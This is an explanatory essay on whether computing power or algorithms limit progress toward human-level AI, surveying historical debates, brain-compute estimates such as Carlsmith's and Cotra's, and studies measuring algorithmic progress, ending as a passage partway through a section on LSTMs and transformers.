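# Hardware or algorithms: what limits human-level AI, and how fast a breakthrough would spread

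## What the two questions ask

Human-level AI means a system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do. Computer scientists have pursued it since the late 1940s, and for almost as long they have disagreed about what stands in the way. Some think computers are too slow, while others think computers are fast enough, or soon will be, but that nobody yet knows how to program them. A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive depends heavily on who is right, because the price of computing power has followed a fairly steady trend and the appearance of new ideas has not.

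A separate question is how long a capability takes to spread once somebody has it working. A program that runs in a laboratory changes little until other people can get it, afford it and see enough benefit to use it, which can take from weeks to decades.

### Compute, algorithms and scaling laws

Compute means computing power. Researchers measure total compute in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication) and the rate of computing in FLOP per second. Most current AI systems are models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. An automatic procedure tunes these parameters on examples. Training compute is the total number of operations used to make a model, and inference compute is the compute used to run the finished model.

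Training a model can take far more computation than running it. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and running takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would then take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as writing thirty billion thousand-token replies at about 2 × 10^14 FLOP each.

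"Algorithm" here means all the methods used to make and run a model, but not the chips. It covers the architecture (how the parameters combine), the training method, and how a developer divides compute between, for example, a bigger model and a longer training run. Data is strictly a separate input, but many measurements of algorithmic progress include it because cleaner text, like a better training method, yields a stronger model for the same compute.

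A scaling law is an empirical curve that relates a model's error to the resources that went into it. Typically the error falls as a power of compute, E = F + aC^(−b), where C is training compute, F is the error that remains however much compute is added, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. With b = 0.05 (an illustrative figure), ten times the compute removes about 11 percent of the error above F, and a thousand times the compute removes about 29 percent. Adding compute therefore reduces error reliably, but large reductions take enormous amounts of it. Each curve belongs to a particular algorithm, and a better algorithm reaches the same error with less compute. The factor by which it reduces the compute needed is its compute-equivalent gain, so a method that needs a quarter of the compute has a gain of four. The curve also predicts only an average error, for instance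 on guessing the next token, and researchers can't determine from that alone when a model will be able to run an experiment or argue a case in court.

### Bottlenecks come in degrees

The bottleneck is the input that would bring the result forward most if it alone increased. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human-level AI needs a billionfold improvement on today's systems, or about thirty doublings, and that any mix of cheaper chips and better algorithms will do. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years and algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, the total is one and a half doublings a year, and human-level AI arrives in year 20. If chips improved twice as fast, it would arrive in year 15. If algorithms improved twice as fast, it would arrive in year 12. Algorithms are therefore the bottleneck in this example, but hardware still matters, since faster chip progress would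 save five years, compared with eight for algorithms.

The example assumes that chips and ideas can substitute for each other, but perhaps they can't. If human-level AI needs a particular discovery that no number of chips can replace, doubling the compute would bring the date forward only by helping people make that discovery. Much of the historical argument is about whether such missing discoveries exist.

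### Programming, ideas or raw power

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing considered how a computer could do well at the imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. This tests only conversation, so it is narrower than human-level AI. Turing concluded that "the problem is mainly one of programming". Engineers would have to improve the machines somewhat, but probably not their speed, since the parts of a 1950 computer already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He was more worried about the labour of programming. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people would need fifty years, even if they discarded none of their work.

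Turing proposed to get round this by programming a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then teaching it. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again, much as evolution does, but choosing the alterations with some intelligence. This is recognisably machine learning. It leaves less work for the programmers but more for the computer, which has to learn from scratch with each new design. Turing's speed comparison doesn't obviously account for this extra computation. It also compares one component with one nerve cell, whereas a brain runs billions of cells at once.

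John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, thought a lack of understanding was holding back human-level AI. He wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He reported that most researchers believed human-level AI needed new fundamental ideas, and concluded that nobody could predict when it would arrive. His favourite example was chess. A machine had to be able to examine 200 million positions a second to beat a world champion by brute force, and no human player does that. McCarthy argued that when a computer needs a vast amount of computation to match a person, its designers haven't understood how the person does it, and that far less computation should be enough once they do.

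Hans Moravec, a roboticist and former student of McCarthy's who had been trying to make a computer see, thought this was backwards. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he estimated that the machines in AI laboratories were a million times less powerful than a human nervous system, and that about a decade of falling prices could close the gap. He compared the problem to flight. Designers with weak engines struggle, but with a strong enough engine even a shingle will fly, and people can then refine the wings from experience. He argued that weak computers forced researchers to look for efficient shortcuts that might not exist. With more power, they could test crude schemes against each other and build on whichever worked. He criticized colleagues who wanted to find the laws of intelligence first, and asked where space travel would be if rocket engineers had waited for universal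 laws of rocket construction.

In a short reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also argued that if brute force could solve vision, somebody should be able to show it working slowly. Moravec's own figures implied that an existing computer should be able to process one large picture fully in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

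This is a good argument, and it applies well beyond vision. If a capability lacks only speed, researchers should be able to demonstrate it in slow motion. But the demonstration needs the finished program, and a researcher who waits two days for each picture can't try many programs. Moravec's case for power rested largely on trying many. McCarthy allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase. So both men could have been right, because the computers of 1976 might have been enough to run a program that people would find only by using much faster ones.

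Two decades later, Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) offered history as evidence. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) because research groups multiplied and bought cheaper machines. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs that read print, recognised speech and steered vehicles across country began to work.

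The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that people already thought chess, vision and speech were limited by computing power. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields for that reason and had chosen problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge. Success in chess therefore can't show that those other problems were also limited by computing power. Hanson also asked why, if computing power per researcher sets the pace of progress, we shouldn't dismiss most of the researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

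Moravec answered with a small model. A thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, full human performance takes 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year, so they succeed in year 20. Dismissing half of them and doubling the computing of the rest moves the date to year 19. Keeping only ten, each with a supercomputer, moves it to year 14. These earlier dates hold only if the smaller group can still make every discovery in time, and Moravec doubted that ten people could, because a lot of research depends on luck and therefore on the number of attempts. He claimed only that computing power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances", and conceded that a sudden, large increase in it would expose other bottlenecks. Hanson noted that the model did not account for how the rate of discovery depends on people and machines together. If adding people never brought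 diminishing returns, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of researchers when the hardware became cheap enough.

Moravec's approach at least yields a date, though the date has moved. In the 1970s he expected human-level AI to take a decade, but he later moved the date to about 2030. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) attributes the delay to two things: his estimate of the computing power a human mind needs had risen a hundredfold, and nobody had paid for the giant machine he first had in mind.

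Rich Sutton, who works on machines that learn by trial and reward, made the best-known case for compute in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps for a while and then stops helping, and eventually a method that uses more computation overtakes it. In chess that method was deep search. In Go, some twenty years later, it was search combined with learning from games the program played against itself. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and neural networks later beat the older statistics. The Go result counts against McCarthy's view that Go programs were weak because they could not split a position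 into parts and analyse them separately, as people do. Sutton writes that the long effort to exploit Go's special features proved irrelevant, or worse.

Algorithms still matter in Sutton's argument. Search and learning are algorithms, and somebody had to invent versions that keep improving as compute grows. Sutton rejects writing human understanding of chess or grammar into the program. That is advice about which algorithms to look for, and it leaves open whether the existing ones are good enough. When the economist Brad DeLong reposted the essay, he raised a related doubt by asking within what range of problems the pattern holds (DeLong 2025, *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*). It's a fair question, since Sutton's examples all have a clear measure of success, such as a game won or a word correctly transcribed.

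### From a working result to an economic effect

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first working version through products to routine use. Four events in this process are easily confused, though each has its own timing. A working result exists when a system does the task in a laboratory. A product exists when outsiders can obtain the system. Routine use begins when many people rely on it habitually rather than just trying it once. An economic effect is a change in what firms produce, what it costs them or whom they employ, and it may not appear until firms have reorganised their work around the new tool.

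Speech recognition shows how long routine use can lag behind a demonstration. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, a program that could handle any English speaker and a vocabulary of several thousand words. By the time Moravec wrote his 1998 paper, companies were selling several dictation and voice-control programs for personal computers. Yet in 2007 McCarthy observed that most people who had tried instructing a computer by voice had gone back to the keyboard and mouse because they were more convenient. Fifteen years after the demonstration, speech recognition was still not in routine use on the desktop. United Airlines, however, had successfully replaced the keypad menu on its flight-information line with speech recognition. Pressing telephone keys is much less convenient than using a keyboard and mouse, which probably explains much of the difference.

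How fast human-level AI would spread depends partly on what had been holding it up. If enough chips already exist and only the algorithm is missing, which forecasters call a hardware overhang, existing machines could run a newly discovered algorithm at once, though people and firms would still take time to adopt it. If the algorithm comes first, it has to wait for chips, as happened with neural networks. Ford (2018), in *Architects of Intelligence*, traces them back at least to the 1950s and describes a very small group that kept developing them from the 1980s on, until computing power and data caught up and a neural network won a major image-recognition contest in 2012.

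Enough hardware for one training run may also be far too little to run millions of copies. Moravec expected large computers at the factory to do the learning and cheap machines to run copies of the result. That works only if a copy is cheap to run. In the ten-researcher version of the model he sent Hanson, human-level AI exists in year 14, but each one costs $10 million a year, and few applications are worth that much. At the model's halving rate, the cost would take almost seven more years to fall to $100,000, the salary of one of the model's researchers.

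## Is existing hardware enough for a human-level mind?

In the model Moravec sent Hanson, full human performance requires 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. He derived figures like this from his work on the retina. He thought about 10^9 calculations per second would be enough to detect edges and motion as the retina does, and he multiplied by about a hundred thousand to cover the rest of the brain. If he was roughly right, computers as powerful as a brain have been on sale for years, and something other than hardware must explain why human-level AI didn't arrive with them.

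### Estimating the brain's computing power

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2020, compares several ways to estimate how many FLOP per second would be enough for any cognitive task a brain can do. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. The tasks include solving a complicated software problem within an hour and reviewing a scientific paper within a week. The smallest sufficient number could be much lower than his estimates. He compares the brain to the only bridge across a river. Counting its bricks would show that 100,000 are enough for a bridge, but not whether a better design would need half as many.

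*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) summarises Carlsmith's study and explains the count he trusts most. A neuron, or nerve cell, signals by sending an electrical pulse called a spike along a fibre that branches to thousands of junctions, called synapses, with other neurons. When a spike reaches a synapse, it can make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses every second. A simple model needs about one FLOP to calculate how each of these spikes affects the next neuron, and he allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. That gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

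The same budget, divided among all the neurons, gives each one between 100 and a million FLOP per second for computing whether it fires. The top of that range covers more detail than Carlsmith expects most computational neuroscientists to think necessary. He is less sure about learning, which changes the synapses themselves, but many of those changes are slow and so probably take little compute to model. Electric fields, non-neuronal cells and chemical signals that diffuse between cells may also process information. He guesses that these add little to the total because they are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes.

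One way to check this count is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, needs about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture. A person recognises about ten pictures a second, so the network would need about 10^10 FLOP per second to keep up. If classifying pictures as well as people do takes 100 times as much computing, and this job occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain, then the estimate for the whole brain is 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second. Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up", and his less central choices give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second.

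Estimates of the brain's computing power based on the retina are now higher than Moravec's. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina adapts to changing light and anticipates movement. Neural networks that predict its output use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the retina, and scaling them up gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second for the brain. But nobody has shown that the retina's functions require networks that large, and Carlsmith gives these estimates little weight.

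Physics provides a looser limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore do at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. This isn't a strict ceiling, because the brain may not compute by anything like ordinary arithmetic, but several of Carlsmith's experts were confident that the true requirement is far below it. He also mentions two comparisons of how fast brains and computers move information, neither of which he had checked. One suggests 10^14 FLOP per second or less, and the other suggests 10^16 to 3 × 10^17.

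Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance of needing more than 10^21. These are his own estimates, and he says the experts he reached may have leaned towards low figures. In an informal poll at an earlier workshop on copying whole brains into computers, participants favoured a level of detail that would need between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP per second. A faithful copy presumably needs more detail than a machine that only has to match the brain's abilities, which may account for part of the gap. The rest comes from disagreement about the burden of proof. Some neuroscientists start with a simple model that has had some success and want evidence that more detail matters, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and want evidence that any of it can be left out.

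### A lifetime of computing

Carlsmith noted that in 2020 a V100 chip costing about $10,000 could do up to 10^14 FLOP per second, and Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer costing about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10^17. Fugaku's speed already exceeded the top of his main range. Nvidia rates its H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, at about 10^15 FLOP per second for 16-bit arithmetic, so a single chip now reaches Carlsmith's central figure, and newer chips are faster.

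Running a mind is only part of the cost, because a system also has to learn. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain working at 10^15 FLOP per second does about 10^24 FLOP between birth and the age of thirty. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4, released in 2025. On these figures GPT-4's training took as much computing as twenty human lives up to the age of thirty, and Grok 4's took as much as five hundred. The comparison changes a good deal across Carlsmith's range:

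| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | H100 chips with the same rated speed | Thirty years' total (FLOP) | GPT-4's training, in 30-year lives | Grok 4's training, in 30-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.01 | 10^22 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10^15 | 1 | 10^24 | 20 | 500 |
| 10^17 | 100 | 10^26 | 0.2 | 5 |

Even in the bottom row, training Grok 4 took more compute than a lifetime of human thought. Only the unlikely high estimates reverse this result. At 10^21 FLOP per second, running one mind would take a million H100s at their rated speed, and running it for thirty years would take 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

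Many people infer from numbers like these that there is already a hardware overhang. They reason that because a person learns to do a person's work with about 10^24 FLOP, and developers have used hundreds of times that on a single model, what's missing must be the right algorithm. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, thinks a single gaming graphics card could be enough to run a human-level system.

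The inference combines two claims. The first is that enough chips already exist to run human-level systems, which depends on the brain's speed. If so, the first such system could quickly become many, as AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* notes. The second is that somebody could find the algorithm before developers have scaled up training to the largest runs they could manage, which a contributor to the online discussion *Taboo “compute overhang”* defines as a "pre-AGI" overhang. This depends on how much computation learning takes, so the lifetime figure is the relevant one. The first claim could be true and the second false, since a mind that takes little computation to run might still take a great deal to train.

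Present language models need relatively little compute to run, but they learn from far more text than anybody could read. A 100-billion-parameter model processing text at human reading speed, about four words a second, would need only about 10^12 FLOP per second, a thousandth of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person on the order of a hundred lifetimes to read.

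### Memory and bandwidth

The table compares only arithmetic, but a computer also has to store numbers and move them to its arithmetic units. Carlsmith assumes that it can do both well enough to keep those units busy, and warns that nobody can tell from his figures alone whether a particular machine would be enough. Memory has been the limit before. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he had nowhere to store about 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights (the numbers that give each synapse's strength), so his program had to regenerate the anatomy at every time step.

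An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. If a human-level system had to store one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, it would need between 1,250 and 12,500 H100s, even though a single chip might be fast enough to do the arithmetic. Bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, is another problem. An H100 reads about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second, so it must use each byte for about 300 operations to reach its rated speed. Carlsmith allows only 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike at a synapse. A single simulated brain would therefore leave most of the chips' arithmetic capacity idle, unless it shared its stored weights with other copies running at the same time.

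This makes a human-level mind seem to need much more hardware than a single chip, but it doesn't rule one out on existing hardware. Training Grok 4 within a hundred days would have required at least 58,000 H100s, or their equivalent, running at their full rated speed. That is several times the number needed to store the synapses. The bridge comparison also applies to memory, since nobody knows whether an artificial mind would need a stored number for every synapse.

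### What evolution had already done

A baby may be born with some grasp of what faces look like, how objects behave and how languages are structured, and it certainly has a brain that learns quickly from little experience. The 10^24 FLOP of a human life doesn't include the computation that went into developing any of this.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative" AI with the algorithms of 2020. She defined this as AI with an economic effect on the scale of raising world growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent, so her definition is based on impact rather than human-level ability. Because nobody knows which biological process is the right comparison for training, she tried several and gave each a probability.

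Cotra set the median for the lifetime calculation at about 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the brain's total. She did this partly because models need so much more data than people, and partly because a comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts found that the human versions usually cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture. She gave the lifetime calculation only a 5 percent chance of being right.

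The other extreme is all the computing that animals' nervous systems have done since neurons appeared. Cotra assumed the typical ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm, doing about 10^4 FLOP per second. With 10^21 of them alive at any time over about 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 FLOP. She gave this comparison a 10 percent chance of being the right one, and another 10 percent to the possibility that even 10^41 FLOP wouldn't be enough.

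Most of her probability, 65 percent, went to versions of a calculation that treats the future system as a very large neural network:

training compute = F × H × N

F is the compute the model uses for each second of its experience, which she put at 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. H is the horizon, roughly the number of seconds of experience it takes to find out whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. N is the number of such trials, and it grows with the number of parameters, which she put at about 3 × 10^14. A model that learns to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, so its horizon is about a second. If it has to learn from how whole projects turn out, the horizon could be months or years. Her medians run from about 10^31 FLOP for short horizons to about 10^38 for long ones, and she called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. (The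 remaining 10 percent went to a version in which the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.)

The comparison with the whole of evolution gives a figure 10^17 times larger than the comparison with one human life. The evolutionary figure is probably far too high, though, because it counts all the computation in a blind search. Nothing in natural selection kept that total low. Ecology set the size of animal populations, and luck often decided which animals survived. The result of the search was also fairly small, since the human genome holds about 750 megabytes and only some of that concerns the brain. Cotra notes that training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP, less than all animal life performed in a single second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the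 first tiny jellyfish-like animals.

Evolution's work still matters for the overhang argument, because 10^24 FLOP is enough for thirty years of learning only after someone has found the learning rules and starting state that a human baby has. People who believe only the algorithm is missing assume that researchers can find these with vastly less trial and error than evolution used.

In 2020 Cotra argued that if a training run using about a human lifetime's compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have paid for one, since training AlphaStar had cost only about $1 million. Grok 4's estimated training compute is about half the median of her lifetime-based estimate, and it used better algorithms than those of 2020, but it didn't raise economic growth to 30 percent a year. This is good evidence that existing methods plus a few hundred lifetimes of compute are not enough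 for transformative AI. It doesn't show what is missing, because the result would have been the same if existing methods only needed more compute, such as 10^31 FLOP.

### Why a brain's compute may be the wrong guide

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that all of these comparisons are useless for forecasting. A brain consumes about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI should arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone can see that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they will also use computation in completely different ways, and that people take the comparison of computation more seriously only because they know less about it.

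In Yudkowsky's account, the date of human-level AI depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can plot only the available hardware. Knowledge accumulates, so the hardware requirement should fall over time, but a biological estimate doesn't include how fast it falls. Yudkowsky is also confident that a good enough designer could build a human-level mind that uses less computation than a brain. Neurons rarely fire more than about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel that a fast chip could do more efficiently in sequence. He adds that general intelligence evolved recently, and that biology seldom makes complicated new things efficient.

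The energy comparison is a strong argument against using the brain to predict a date, but a weaker one against Carlsmith's claim that a certain speed is enough. A brain made of cells needs only twenty watts, but an engineer with a silicon chip has no obvious way to take advantage of that. A general-purpose computer, however, can run any algorithm, including one that imitates how neurons affect each other. Carlsmith's main estimate is the speed needed for that imitation. If he has included every process that matters, a machine of that speed with enough memory could do a brain's work, and a better design would only lower the requirement. Yudkowsky is, if anything, more optimistic than Carlsmith about what existing hardware could do.

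Smaller animals show that having enough hardware is weak evidence of when the software will arrive. Yudkowsky writes that if enough hardware made the software easy to find, computers should match the agility and vision of spiders better than they do. The nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of the connections between them since 1986. At Cotra's figure of 10^4 FLOP per second for each worm, an H100 can do the arithmetic for a hundred billion of them. Yet Carlsmith reports that, as of 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. By McCarthy's slow-motion test, speed wasn't the obstacle, because researchers had more than enough of it for decades but lacked measurements and understanding. However, copying a particular animal is a stricter task than building a machine with similar abilities.

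Cotra turned her estimates into dates by combining them with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. She gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors* in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten. The newsletter's 2026 article *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that her forecasts of spending and chip prices held up fairly well, but that she badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and later data suggested 200 percent. The article also credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI sooner than Cotra did, though the entirely new kind of method he thought might produce it hadn't appeared.

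Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model put the median at 2043, and a recalculation with the newer growth figures moved it to 2030. The new date is closer to current opinion, though that doesn't show it is correct. Most of the thirteen-year change came from revising the assumed speed of algorithmic progress, while the estimate of the brain's computing power stayed the same.

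## How much past progress came from algorithms rather than computing power

The figure of 200 percent a year for algorithmic progress, meaning that efficiency triples each year, is an estimate. Researchers can count the operations in a training run, but they have to infer how good the algorithm was from how well the model performs.

### Measuring an algorithm in units of compute

An algorithm's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts training compute. This factor may differ between small and large training runs, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define it as a function of compute in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If an old algorithm reaches some level of performance with compute C, and a new one reaches the same level with C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain at C.

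Whether the gain changes with C depends on the two scaling laws. Suppose the old algorithm's error, above the part that no amount of compute removes, is aC^(−b), and the new algorithm's is a′C^(−b′). Setting the two errors equal gives

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/b′) × C^(1 − b/b′)

If the exponents b and b′ are the same, C drops out, and the new algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in every run. The improvement is scale-dependent if the new algorithm has the larger exponent, because its error then falls faster as compute grows, and the gain grows too.

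Researchers can estimate algorithmic gains by comparing existing models or by running controlled experiments. One experiment from outside machine learning used SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions at once. Computer scientists restored old machines and old solvers, then ran 2019 solvers on hardware from about 1999 and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so twenty years of better algorithms helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware. AI researchers have had to use less direct methods because a 1999 computer is far too slow to train a modern language model.

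### Estimates from existing models

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI reimplemented a series of image-recognition networks and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 15 months. However, that rate depends on using AlexNet's accuracy as the standard. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), estimated a halving time of 7.7 months at 60 percent accuracy but only 0.67 months at 88 percent. Old networks would need enormous compute to reach the highest levels, if they could reach them at all, so any algorithm that gets there looks like a huge advance.

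For language models, Ho and colleagues collected the test results of more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023. Each result measures how well a model predicts text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, a standard research collection. They fitted a scaling law in which better algorithms stretch both the model and its data a little further each year:

error = E + A/(N·e^(gt))^α + B/(D·e^(ht))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the time in years. The rates g and h describe how fast algorithms improve the use of parameters and data, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues' best estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, so efficiency nearly triples each year. The first version of the paper gives a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months, and the published version gives a wider 90 percent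 interval of 2 to 22 months.

Extending this rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000 times, though later papers usually apply the figure to the whole period from 2012. The compute used in training runs grew about a millionfold over the same nine years. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58 percent of the combined growth and algorithms for 42 percent. But Ho and colleagues warn that the 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and that no two models in their data differ in efficiency by even 10,000 times.

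*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a more basic problem. The fitted equation treats all developers in the same year as having equally good algorithms. In reality some have better algorithms than others, and this may affect how much data and compute they choose to use. If the developers with the best algorithms also train on the most data, researchers who fit the equation will attribute some of the algorithms' benefit to the data, and their estimate of algorithmic progress will be too low. If developers with better algorithms use less data because they can stay ahead without it, the estimate will be too high. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and algorithm quality lowered the estimate to 16.5 percent, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93 percent.

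Some evidence suggests that the actual estimate is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed give an exponent β of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so it could be about nine times too high. Because the rate compounds, if the correction applied to the whole estimate, the efficiency gain over those nine years would fall from 22,000-fold to about threefold. Whitfill presents this as a first pass, and the exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues, for example, attribute their low figure to the scale of the models in their data.

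One partial remedy is to measure the effect of compute only among models that share an algorithm. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 tests into one capability score. Within each generation of Meta's Llama models, which share a recipe but differ in training compute, the score rose by an average of 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among the most capable models, the part of the score that compute doesn't explain rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better algorithms and data therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This estimate depends heavily on the Llama generation used. Llama 2 gives a factor of 4 a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

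Anson Ho, first author on both studies, reviewed this evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter. He calls the subject "software progress" because the estimates include better data. The central estimates run from 3 to 20 times a year, and the ranges around them span about 1.1 to 300. His own best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. This guess also covers post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, whereas the older estimate of nearly 3 covers only the first stage, pretraining. A direct comparison supports rapid progress, though not necessarily 10 times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

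Ho also finds his best guess suspicious when he compares it with how much the algorithms have changed. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. If efficiency rose 10 times a year, the later model would be about a million times as efficient. DeepSeek-V3 has several new components, but the two designs are similar enough that it's hard to see where a factor of a million could come from.

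### Taking the inventions out again

Gundlach and colleagues, most of whom work at MIT, tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They began with removal experiments, called ablations, on a small modern language model with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older or different one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

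Most of the components made little difference. The schedule that controls how much each training step changes the parameters gave a gain of less than 5 percent. A newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, gave a gain of 17 percent, and a newer way of marking word order gave 44 percent. The largest gain, 87 percent, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range. AdamW, the modern rule for adjusting parameters, saved a factor of 1.67 compared with an older, simpler rule.

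These gains don't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues put four older components back together, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old one, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55. They compare testing an old component in a modern model to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine may run worse there than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test exaggerates how much engines have improved. They also found that the modern model was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7.

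Some advances were too hard to test on such a small model, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured gains gives a total of about 76, which is still almost 300 times smaller than 22,000.

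*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar result from a University of Chicago team that used a larger model, a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three widely used improvements together gave a gain of about 3.5 times. Two groups have now failed to find anything near the expected gain in small models, so either the gain was never that large or it appears only in larger models.

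### LSTMs, transformers and scale

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. After each token, adjustable gates control how much of the old memory it erases and how much new information it adds. A much earlier word can affect the next prediction only if some trace of it remains in memory after all these updates.

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017. Its attention operation compares each token with all the earlier ones and combines information from those that matter most. The model can therefore draw directly on a word hundreds of tokens back instead of keeping a running memory. It can also process all the tokens in a training passage at once, while an LSTM has to process them in order. This makes transformers much faster to train on parallel chips, but FLOP counts don't reflect that advantage.

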